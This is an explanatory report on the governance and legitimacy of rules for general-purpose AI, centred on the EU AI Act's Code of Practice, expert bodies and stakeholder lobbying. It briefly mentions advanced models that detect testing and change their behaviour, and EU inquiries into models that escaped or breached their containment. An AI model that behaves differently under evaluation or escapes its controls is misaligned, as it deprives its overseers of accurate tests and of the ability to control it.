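# Public and stakeholder input into the rules for general-purpose AI

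## Who writes the rules for general-purpose AI, and what makes them legitimate

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are models that can do many different tasks and that other businesses can build into their own products. European law calls the companies that develop these models and put them on the market providers. Providers are subject to rules from legislatures, regulators and technical standards bodies, as well as their own policies. Public and stakeholder input covers the ways anyone else gets a say in those rules. A stakeholder is an organisation or person with a recognised interest in a rule, such as a provider, a trade union, a copyright owner or a charity. The public is everyone the rules affect.

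Much of the debate concerns the European Union's AI Act, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the most prominent AI regulation in the world. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Those rules are short and state broad duties. To find out what counts as meeting them, providers have to consult codes of practice (voluntary documents that describe how providers can meet a legal duty), technical standards, the Commission's guidelines and company policies.

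The usual reason for building rules in layers like this is speed. The Act took more than three years to pass, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. One threshold that lawmakers did write into the Act shows the risk of fixing details in a statute. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most dangerous class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models were that large when the Act passed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, was written for about 5 to 15 providers. By July 2025 the independent experts who had chaired its drafting were warning that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

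Legislators also leave details to others because the details require technical knowledge. The Act requires providers to test their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the statute alone can't tell legislators which tools qualify. Presumably it is also easier for a parliament to agree on a broad duty than on a precise one. As a result, unelected people make many of the choices that determine how strict a rule is.

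### One duty, from the statute to the company

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most powerful capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 sets no acceptable level of harm and gives no list of tests, so a provider could not tell from the statute alone whether it may release a given model.

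The Code of Practice of July 2025 is the next layer of rules down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter breaks the duty into steps: a company that signs the Code (a signatory) identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not.

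Measures 4.1 and 4.2 set out how a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, which are levels of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. As a hypothetical example, a company might set a tier at the point where a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. The signatory must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether risks are acceptable, and include a safety margin for problems such as tests that don't reveal the model's full abilities. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

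The tiers themselves appear in a document that each company writes for itself. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for this document, drawn mainly from the safety chapter, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. Before the model goes on the market, the company also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include its specification for the model's behaviour: the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, and which topics it should refuse.

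Neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on acceptable risk. The company proposes one, and the AI Office can challenge it. There is a decent case for this approach, since there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model helps to start an epidemic, and a number in a statute would soon be out of date. But setting the limit is still a judgement about what dangers other people should bear. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving providers so much discretion, together with industry's part in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act for long stretches with little human supervision.

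The safety chapter gives the public a modest role. Measure 3.1 lists "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" alongside web searches and literature reviews as examples of ways to gather background information on a risk, so a signatory can use other methods. It must take what it learns into account when it judges the risk, but these methods serve to find out how models affect people, and Measure 4.1 does not require a signatory to ask anyone what level of risk they would accept. The signatory must also describe whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, though it may answer that none do.

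### What a code and a standard do in law

Until a harmonised standard replaces it, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55 and Article 53. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out the basic duties of all general-purpose AI providers on documentation, copyright and training data. Providers that don't sign the code must show compliance by other means. In its *General FAQ* (2025) on the Code, the European Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, enforcement focuses on whether they follow the Code. They can withdraw at any time, and if the text changes, each decides again whether to sign.

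"Voluntary" is therefore accurate but slightly incomplete. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it has more to explain when the AI Office asks how it meets them.

The Code's formal status is weak, and lawmakers recently made it weaker. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision of its own, giving the code general validity across the Union. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the legal duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of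 a board of member-state representatives, and publish its assessment. If it judges a code inadequate, it may write common rules itself under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*.

A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than the Code. One of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes it at the Commission's request, and the Commission reviews the finished text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof. Following the Code gives a company a good argument that it complies, but not this presumption. Harmonised standards have considerable legal force for texts that no parliament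 votes on, and this has brought them before the EU's courts.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for AI. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.

The timetable mostly explains why the EU started with a code. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, one year after the Act entered into force, and Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the date for a code to be ready. Standards take longer to write. JTC 21's current work covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide on access to education. Five years after the committee was founded, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Work on standards for general-purpose models would have been even further behind.

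The Code may remain a stopgap for a long time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission had put off standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, the rules relied almost entirely on voluntary compliance. The Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.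 Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above 9 billion euros.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office soon used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

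The Office may not be able to check a company's reasoning closely. In May 2026, Christoph judged it badly understaffed for its task. If its checks are limited, the wording of the Code and of the companies' own frameworks matters more, and so does who helped shape that wording.

### What legitimacy means

A rule has legitimacy when people have reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they disagree with it. It has perceived legitimacy when they do accept it as rightly made. A rule can have one without the other. A well-staged but empty consultation may win acceptance it has not earned, and people may be indifferent to a careful process. Many scholars use "legitimacy" to mean only the belief. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows the political theorist David Beetham in defining it as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully.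 Surveys can measure this belief, but showing that people have good reason for it takes an argument.

Legality is narrower than legitimacy. A rule is lawful if the body that made it had the authority and followed the prescribed steps, and the Code is lawful because Article 56 provides for it. The same article says the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". Even if this is the law, one can still ask why its wording gives the regulated companies a stronger role than the other groups.

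A rule's legitimacy depends on whether its maker had the right to make it, not on whether people like it. Voters on the losing side of an election often accept laws they dislike, and a majority might approve of a rule that a company made up on its own. Legitimacy also differs from trust, which is an expectation about how someone will behave. A person can trust a company's engineers to test a model carefully and still deny that the company has the right to decide how much risk other people should run.

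Abiri's main evidence for treating legitimacy as separate from good performance is social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the terms of public speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech but not why it should hold that power. This history makes it hard to believe that a safe and useful model will by itself settle who should have authority. However, Abiri's account is an interpretation that rests partly on Abiri's own earlier work, and it does not show that public input would have solved the problem.

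Political scientists commonly distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the EU, separated input legitimacy, which comes from rules reflecting what the governed want, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules solving their problems well. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" or process legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule-makers work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to the people they affect. For a code of practice, one can ask who had a voice in it, whether outsiders could follow how drafts changed and why, and whether the finished measures prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Schmidt argued that strong results can sometimes make up for weak participation, or the reverse, but that a corrupt or biased process undermines both.

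These grounds can conflict. The chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission for a way to make emergency updates to the Code that would take effect immediately. Suppose testers discover that a common safeguard against weapons instructions has stopped working. A new measure within days would protect people best, so output legitimacy favours it. But only a small group would have seen the draft, and the people it affects would have had no chance to object. A three-month consultation would give them that chance, but the safeguard would stay broken in the meantime. As a compromise, the chairs proposed limiting emergency updates to "very rare and exceptional cases" and holding regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from stakeholders.

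### Forms of input

"Consulting the public" can mean very different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating one as if it were another.

| Form | Who takes part | How they come to take part | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who wishes to respond, often mainly organisations | They choose themselves | The decision-maker reads the responses and decides alone |
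| Stakeholder negotiation | Organisations with a recognised interest | The organiser invites or admits them | They bargain over a text, which an authority may then adopt or endorse |
| Citizens' deliberation | A small group of residents | Organisers draw lots, usually balancing for age, sex, region and the like | The group learns, discusses and makes recommendations, usually advisory |
| Voting | Everyone with the right to vote | The law defines the electorate, and each person decides whether to turn out | The count settles the matter, unless the vote is only advisory |
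| Opinion polling | A sample of the population | Researchers select people to mirror the whole | The answers describe opinion and bind nobody |

The factors in the second and third columns limit what anyone can conclude from the result. Ten thousand responses to a consultation show which arguments exist and who cares enough to send them, but not what the public thinks, because the respondents selected themselves. A poll gets closer to what the public thinks, but it records opinions that people may have formed on the spot about a subject they had never considered. A citizens' assembly, the best-known kind of citizens' deliberation, gives its members time to learn, but this makes them less like the rest of the public, who did not have that time.

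Stakeholder bodies represent interests, with little regard to how many people share them. Uuk reported that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a digital-rights group to represent non-commercial members and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial members. This is a sensible way to balance the two groups, but it doesn't show how many Europeans support either.

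The last column separates binding input, which the decision-maker must follow, from advisory input, which it may set aside. The form of input alone does not determine whether it is binding, because a government can promise to enact whatever an assembly recommends and can ignore a referendum that the law makes advisory.

There are five competing views on who should have a say in the rules for general-purpose AI, and how. The first is that elected legislators should decide questions of value and the experts they appoint should decide technical ones, because voters can remove the people in charge. Defenders of stakeholder negotiation want the affected organisations to work out the text together, since they know what a rule will do in practice. Supporters of citizens' assemblies prefer residents picked by lottery, who aren't defending a seat or selling a product. Others think developers should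 ask the public directly how models ought to behave, as some companies have already tried. The fifth view is that none of these approaches gives people a say unless those who provide input have some power over the decision.

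## The case for elected legislators and appointed experts

Many people would leave the rules for general-purpose AI to elected legislators and the experts they appoint, because the public already has its say by voting. Europeans elect the European Parliament directly and choose the national governments whose ministers sit in the Council, and both bodies had to agree to the AI Act. Anyone who dislikes the Act can vote for candidates who promise to change it, but voters have no way to remove the people who respond to a consultation.

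The argument has four premises:

1. Voters authorise legislators and can remove them.
2. Legislators set the aims of the rules and can correct the result if the experts get it wrong.
3. The detail needs knowledge that few people have.
4. Further participation adds cost and delay, and gives the most influence to people with time to spare.

If all four hold, legislators should decide what the rules are for, and specialists who answer to them should work out the rest. Some supporters of participation accept part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022) defends well-planned participation in AI development, but leaves it to democratic institutions to decide which values and norms should be set in law. It adds that exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

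### Five objections to more participation

Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) is the main philosophical statement of this view. It argues against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich begins by denying that AI by itself needs democratic backing. A power needs such backing if it coerces people, has a pervasive effect on their lives or organises social cooperation. States do all three. An AI system does any of these only as part of a larger institution, such as a tax office, and then it is the institution that needs the backing. Himmelreich also separates broad decisions, such as performance standards, from narrow ones, such as which data to train a model on. He thinks democratic institutions should control the broad decisions and leave the narrow ones to developers, because the burdens of democratic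 control outweigh its benefits for narrow decisions.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that social media and search engines reach so far into people's lives only because of their algorithms. The same seems true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But this dispute matters little for the AI Act, which needs democratic authority even on Himmelreich's own test because it is law backed by fines. The more important question is whether existing institutions supply enough of that authority.

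Himmelreich thinks they do, and he next objects that "democratising" AI would duplicate them. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a law such as the AI Act leaves many important choices open. Suppose a law requires generative AI systems to watermark their output. That does not mean legislators have decided that companies may replace their translators with AI as long as the translations are watermarked. This reply may apply too broadly, since every law leaves most things unaddressed, and legislators often leave a matter alone on purpose. The reply is stronger when a law imposes a duty without specifying what the duty requires.

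He is also concerned about how much participation demands of people. Those whom AI is most likely to harm often "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part effectively, so well-placed people can end up controlling a process that is open to everyone. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them more about how to govern a system than how to design it, since design takes more work. They accept that some people will still be unable to take part and that others will have to find out what they need. Poorer people also vote less in many countries, but voting takes an hour every few years rather than several weekends.

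Himmelreich also calls the demand for participation morally myopic, meaning that it produces oversights and moral problems. People at a public meeting about a chatbot, for example, might spend all their time discussing offensive answers, because everyone has seen one, and never discuss whether thieves could steal the model.

Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to ask for it. A majority might vote to keep a hiring tool that discriminates against women, whereas discrimination law protects applicants whatever the majority thinks. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gave oppressed groups effective representation would probably help, though they offer little evidence and concede that other remedies might work better.

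Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that people should have a say even when it doesn't improve the result, because giving them one is how those who build AI treat the people it affects as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. People did not think the algorithm fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after they could discuss and change the division, even though 80 percent of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may simply have learned that no better division existed. The stakes are also much easier to see when sharing out a few goods than in a safety test for a large model.

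The debate continues. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, but they acknowledge that people still disagree about what the term means.

Himmelreich concludes that AI should become more democratic through better administrative and executive decision-making, without broader participation. His case therefore depends a good deal on how well legislatures, agencies and their advisers do their jobs.

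### How far a vote reaches

A European voter may think that no company should release a model with even a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. That preference has to pass through Parliament and the Council, the Commission and its AI Office, the independent chairs who drafted the Code, and the company's own safety framework. Nobody the voter elected has decided how small the chance must be, because neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk.

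By Himmelreich's division of labour, this looks like a failure of the legislature. How much danger the public should bear is a very broad decision, and legislators passed it down until it reached the companies. Voters' authority covers the existence of the duty, the kinds of harm it concerns and the fines, but voters have very little authority over a company's decision to release a model. A defender of elected government can answer that legislators should set the limit themselves, or at least vote on one that experts propose. The gap in voters' authority doesn't show that a citizens' panel should set the limit.

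Abiri gives this answer some support. He argues that rules for AI should come from institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative, so that people can see who made them. But he also asks for reasons that ordinary people can follow and an impartial way to challenge decisions, and an election provides neither for a particular technical measure.

### What experts can settle

Expert regulation can work well under a democratic mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI against six standards from political theory. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for approving medical devices that use AI "adequate" for legitimacy and "strong" for accountability. Manufacturers must provide evidence reviewable by any qualified person, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall a device.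 By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

These ratings are one analyst's. Most of the devices do a single narrow task that reviewers can still check, and the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. The most advanced general-purpose models are harder to oversee, partly because some can detect testing and change their behaviour. Public bodies also need enough staff to do the checking. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office was about to gain its enforcement powers, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

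Even a well-staffed agency can't determine an acceptable level of risk from test results alone. Suppose two biologists agree that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from one in a million to two in a million. One would release the model because of its benefits to medicine, and the other would not. They agree on the science but differ on how to weigh a benefit to many people against a small chance of catastrophe, and their training in biology gives them no special authority on that question. Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, has published a similar argument that good collective decisions about AI also need the values of groups that promote the public interest.

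The third premise is therefore true of much of the detail, such as how to design a test, but not of how much risk to accept. Experts can still be very useful in that decision by telling legislators what each possible limit would probably cost and what harm it would probably prevent.

### Two expert bodies

California tried a fairly open version of the expert model. In September 2024, the month he vetoed a state AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise on governing generative AI. Their working group put a draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form, and two dozen outside experts reviewed it. In June, the group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), with a summary of the feedback and its changes to the draft.

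The group received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds, such as the AI Act's line at 10^25 training operations, saw significant flaws in them, but some thought them necessary and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. In the final text, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on training compute alone. It also acknowledged that companies might challenge mandatory disclosure on free-speech grounds and discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.

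Other criticisms had less effect. Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI companies had been more cooperative about safety. Bommasani and colleagues reported this complaint and others, and said they still disagreed with many of them. That is more than many consultations offer, but they did not give reasons for each criticism they rejected or name the respondents, so a reader can't trace a particular change to a particular submission.

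The bigger limitation is that the group chose its own subject. It read the governor's request as being mainly about the most capable models, and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Commenters still raised work and training, which the group listed as topics for further inquiry. The group relied on a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians for the views of the general public. In that survey, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. The group's feedback form was a good way to find errors and missing arguments, but brought in few people from outside the professional debate.

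The EU's Scientific Panel has a continuing role in enforcement. The European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 experts for two-year terms. At least one comes from each member state and no more than three from any country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members must publish a declaration of interests and may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers or take instructions from anyone.

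The Panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". If a simple majority of members suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the Panel can formally warn the AI Office, which may then use its enforcement powers. With the support of a third of its members, the Panel can also ask the Office to request information from a provider, though the Office may refuse. By November 2026, the Panel had contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their controls, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

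This is a sensible use of experts because they look for dangers, while elected governments and their officials remain responsible for acting on them. The Panel must also publish its opinions and recommendations, except for confidential business information. Its independence rules cover money and outside pressure, but they can't make its members neutral about risk, and having members of different nationalities doesn't guarantee a range of views on how cautious to be. The EU represents wider interests through the separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

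### Testing behind closed doors

The US federal government has been much less open. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a US legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses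 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Voters can't hold a president to account for decisions they can't see, so this system seems to fall short of the first premise even though an elected president is responsible for it. The government has reason to keep its test questions about biological weapons secret, because publishing them could help people build such weapons and let companies train their models to pass. These risks don't justify hiding the grounds on which officials may hold a model back, or who makes the decision. California's working group explained itself better, even though it had no power over any company.

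### Correcting the rules, and what votes convey

The EU can change its AI law fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight months later, in July 2026. That is fast for EU legislation but slow compared with AI companies, which release new models every few months. When the experts' standards for high-risk systems were late, legislators used the Omnibus to postpone the rules rather than overrule the experts.

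A statute can let officials make corrections faster. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide a way to change both a threshold's level and what it measures. The AI Act does some of this. The Commission can put a model in the most dangerous class on other grounds, such as its number of users, even if its training fell below the compute threshold, and an alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt it to do so. This solves much of the problem of speed, but it leaves the corrections to officials, and legislators have to notice if the officials get them wrong.

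Legislators learn rather little from elections about what to look for. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. Uuk relayed a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since people can worry about AI and still vote mainly on the cost of living. Congress could not learn even from a landslide won on AI whether the government needs 30 or 90 days to test a model. But the election changed who can hold hearings and demand documents about the testing framework from January 2027, which is a substantial form of public control.

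Ballot measures are clearer evidence of voters' views because each covers a single issue. On the same day, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Nearly all went against the industry, whose only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

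Legislators can learn from these votes that many communities don't want to accept the local burdens of AI, which the California group had left out of its report, but not how voters think a company should test its models. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still vote against a data centre next door, and a company that can't build in one town can build in another and release the same model. A referendum could address acceptable risk directly, but whoever wrote the question would decide which limits voters could choose from.

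## The case for negotiation among stakeholders

Supporters of stakeholder negotiation want to get the missing detail from the people who deal with AI models directly. Under their approach, the companies that must follow a rule would work out its text with the groups it affects.

Each side knows things that officials are likely to miss. AI companies, for example, worried that if they reported a serious incident to the AI Office, someone might later use the report against them. A company with that worry will report as little as it can, so the drafters of the EU's Code added a line stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the policy researcher Laura Caroli describes in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. Authors, meanwhile, usually can't find out whether a company trained a model on their books. Nina George of the European Writers' Council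 explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting of the Code, that without a list of titles, writers can't check whether a company has respected their opt-out. A drafter who never spoke to either group could easily write a reporting duty that companies evade and an opt-out that nobody can enforce.

Companies may also follow a rule more readily if they helped to write it. They will understand it, and they will find it harder to call it unworkable later if they had a chance to point out the impractical parts. Caroli warned in early 2025 that if the drafting became a process "against" industry, the Code would have "no legitimacy". This is a prediction about whether companies would accept the Code, and the public could still have good reason to object to a code that satisfied every company.

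In a negotiation, each party can withhold something that the others want. Workers can strike, for example, and their employer can refuse a pay rise. An AI company can refuse to sign a voluntary code. A privacy group can criticise the code or walk out, but companies and officials can carry on without it. Supporters of negotiation therefore have to show that groups with little bargaining power can still affect the code's text.

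### How the EU drafted its Code

The AI Act gives the parties unequal standing, since Article 56 has providers "participate" in drawing up a code while civil society and others "may support the process". The same article tells the Office to aim for a code that takes "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", which protects their interests without entitling those parties to take part in the drafting. Article 56 does not contain the phrase "involvement of all interested parties", which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical history of the drafting, attributes to it.

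On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part and opened a public consultation, which drew nearly 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening meeting on 30 September. The Office appointed 13 independent experts, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs, to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered how companies should assess the risks of the most advanced models, reduce those risks by technical means, and organise themselves to manage them. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote California's report on frontier AI, was a vice-chair.

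The chairs and vice-chairs wrote every draft themselves. Each working group had about 300 participants, according to MediaLaws. Participants could answer online polls, send in questions, fill in a questionnaire after each draft, or apply for one of about ten speaking slots at a meeting.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November. The chairs acknowledged that it was "light in detail", listed open questions, and gave participants two weeks to comment. The second draft, twice as long, followed on 19 December, with a comment period that ran over Christmas to 15 January. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to respond. Drafting then slowed, and the Code missed its legal deadline of 2 May. The final text appeared on 10 July, and the Commission judged it adequate on 1 August, one day before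 the duties it explains began to apply.

In each round, providers met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops, beginning on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period, justifies these workshops by calling providers "the main addressees of the Code", and promises transparency about the discussions. This is a fair but limited reason. A company that has to run a test can say how long it takes, and it may not want to explain its security to an audience that includes its rivals.

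Most of the thousand participants were consulted. They sent in comments, and other people decided what to do with them. The providers were much closer to negotiating, because they could discuss the text with its drafters and the Commission wanted them to sign it at the end.

### Why both sides felt outnumbered

Industry and civil society each complained of being under-represented, and each had a figure to prove it.

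Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, wrote in a November 2024 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that providers of general-purpose models made up about 4 percent of all stakeholders. That is roughly 40 of the around 1,000 stakeholders. Google also complained to the Commission, in a private meeting in January 2025, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

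The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, however, states that only 11 percent of participants represented civil society and nearly half came from industry. It does not say how many participants it counted. If it counted the same 1,000, about 110 were from civil society and nearly 500 from industry. If it counted the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved, the numbers would be about 44 and nearly 200.

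Both complaints can be true because providers are a small part of industry. Most of the businesses that took part don't develop large models, and many build products on other companies' models instead. Providers could therefore object that about 24 of every 25 participants would never have to follow the Code, while human rights groups could object that business representatives outnumbered people from civil society by about four to one.

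Caroli gave a third figure that fits less well with the others, putting industry at roughly 20 percent of participants, and wrote that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered it. Some of the gap may come from how the sources classified participants. Caroli counts copyright owners' organisations as civil society, but a publishers' association could just as well count as industry. One source may also have counted people while the other counted organisations. Neither source includes its calculations, so it isn't possible to say which is right.

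The number of participants matters less than how much time each group had with the drafters and how many staff it could spare to prepare. Participants never voted on the text, and the chairs could adopt a point that one person made and ignore one that 500 people made. Civil society groups often had one or two people following the whole process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An unnamed member of a nonprofit told its investigators that the big technology companies have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. That may be an exaggeration, but with only two to four weeks to comment on each draft, even a much smaller difference would matter.

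Neither civil society nor industry was united. Caroli divides civil society into groups worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, groups that defend consumers and human rights, and organisations of copyright owners. Industry included the largest providers, smaller ones, firms that build on their models, and open-source developers. Counting them all as one bloc hides their differences. For example, a small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model wants the provider to disclose a lot about that model, which puts the firm closer to the consumer groups on that issue.

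### The lobbying dispute

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, carried out its investigation with the German group LobbyControl. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to EU governments. They concluded in spring 2025 that the largest technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code.

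According to the investigation, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Other participants could not unmute themselves or write comments in working group meetings. They sent in questions beforehand and voted on them. Officials normally took the ten most popular, though sources said the officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. The deadline to ask for a speaking slot could pass before participants had seen the document under discussion. Sources also said the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, never got one, and wrote down the names on screen to look for allies.

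Civil society organisations got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws appears to be mistaken in claiming that civil society never had a workshop. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared that the Code would be weaker without them, even though staying might make the result look better than it was.

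The investigators are campaigners, and readers can't check what their anonymous sources said, but the Commission's own website confirms that access was unequal. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been equally able to take part through "the same channels". The second claim is hard to defend, because everyone could use the working groups but only providers had a workshop in every round. The Commission would have done better to repeat its reason for the difference.

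In the first draft, the chairs said they wanted a process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". When they published the third draft, they planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This was a real concession, but it came in the last round of comments.

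Industry replied that providers deserved more influence than they had. Padova and Thess pointed to the wording of Article 56 and called the Code "a legal instrument, and not a political vehicle". They worried that if others took over the process, the Code would drift off topic and not work in practice. Their reading of "participate" is reasonable, and the Act clearly treats providers differently. But it gives them no right to prevail, and the final text must take account of everyone's interests however the meetings were organised.

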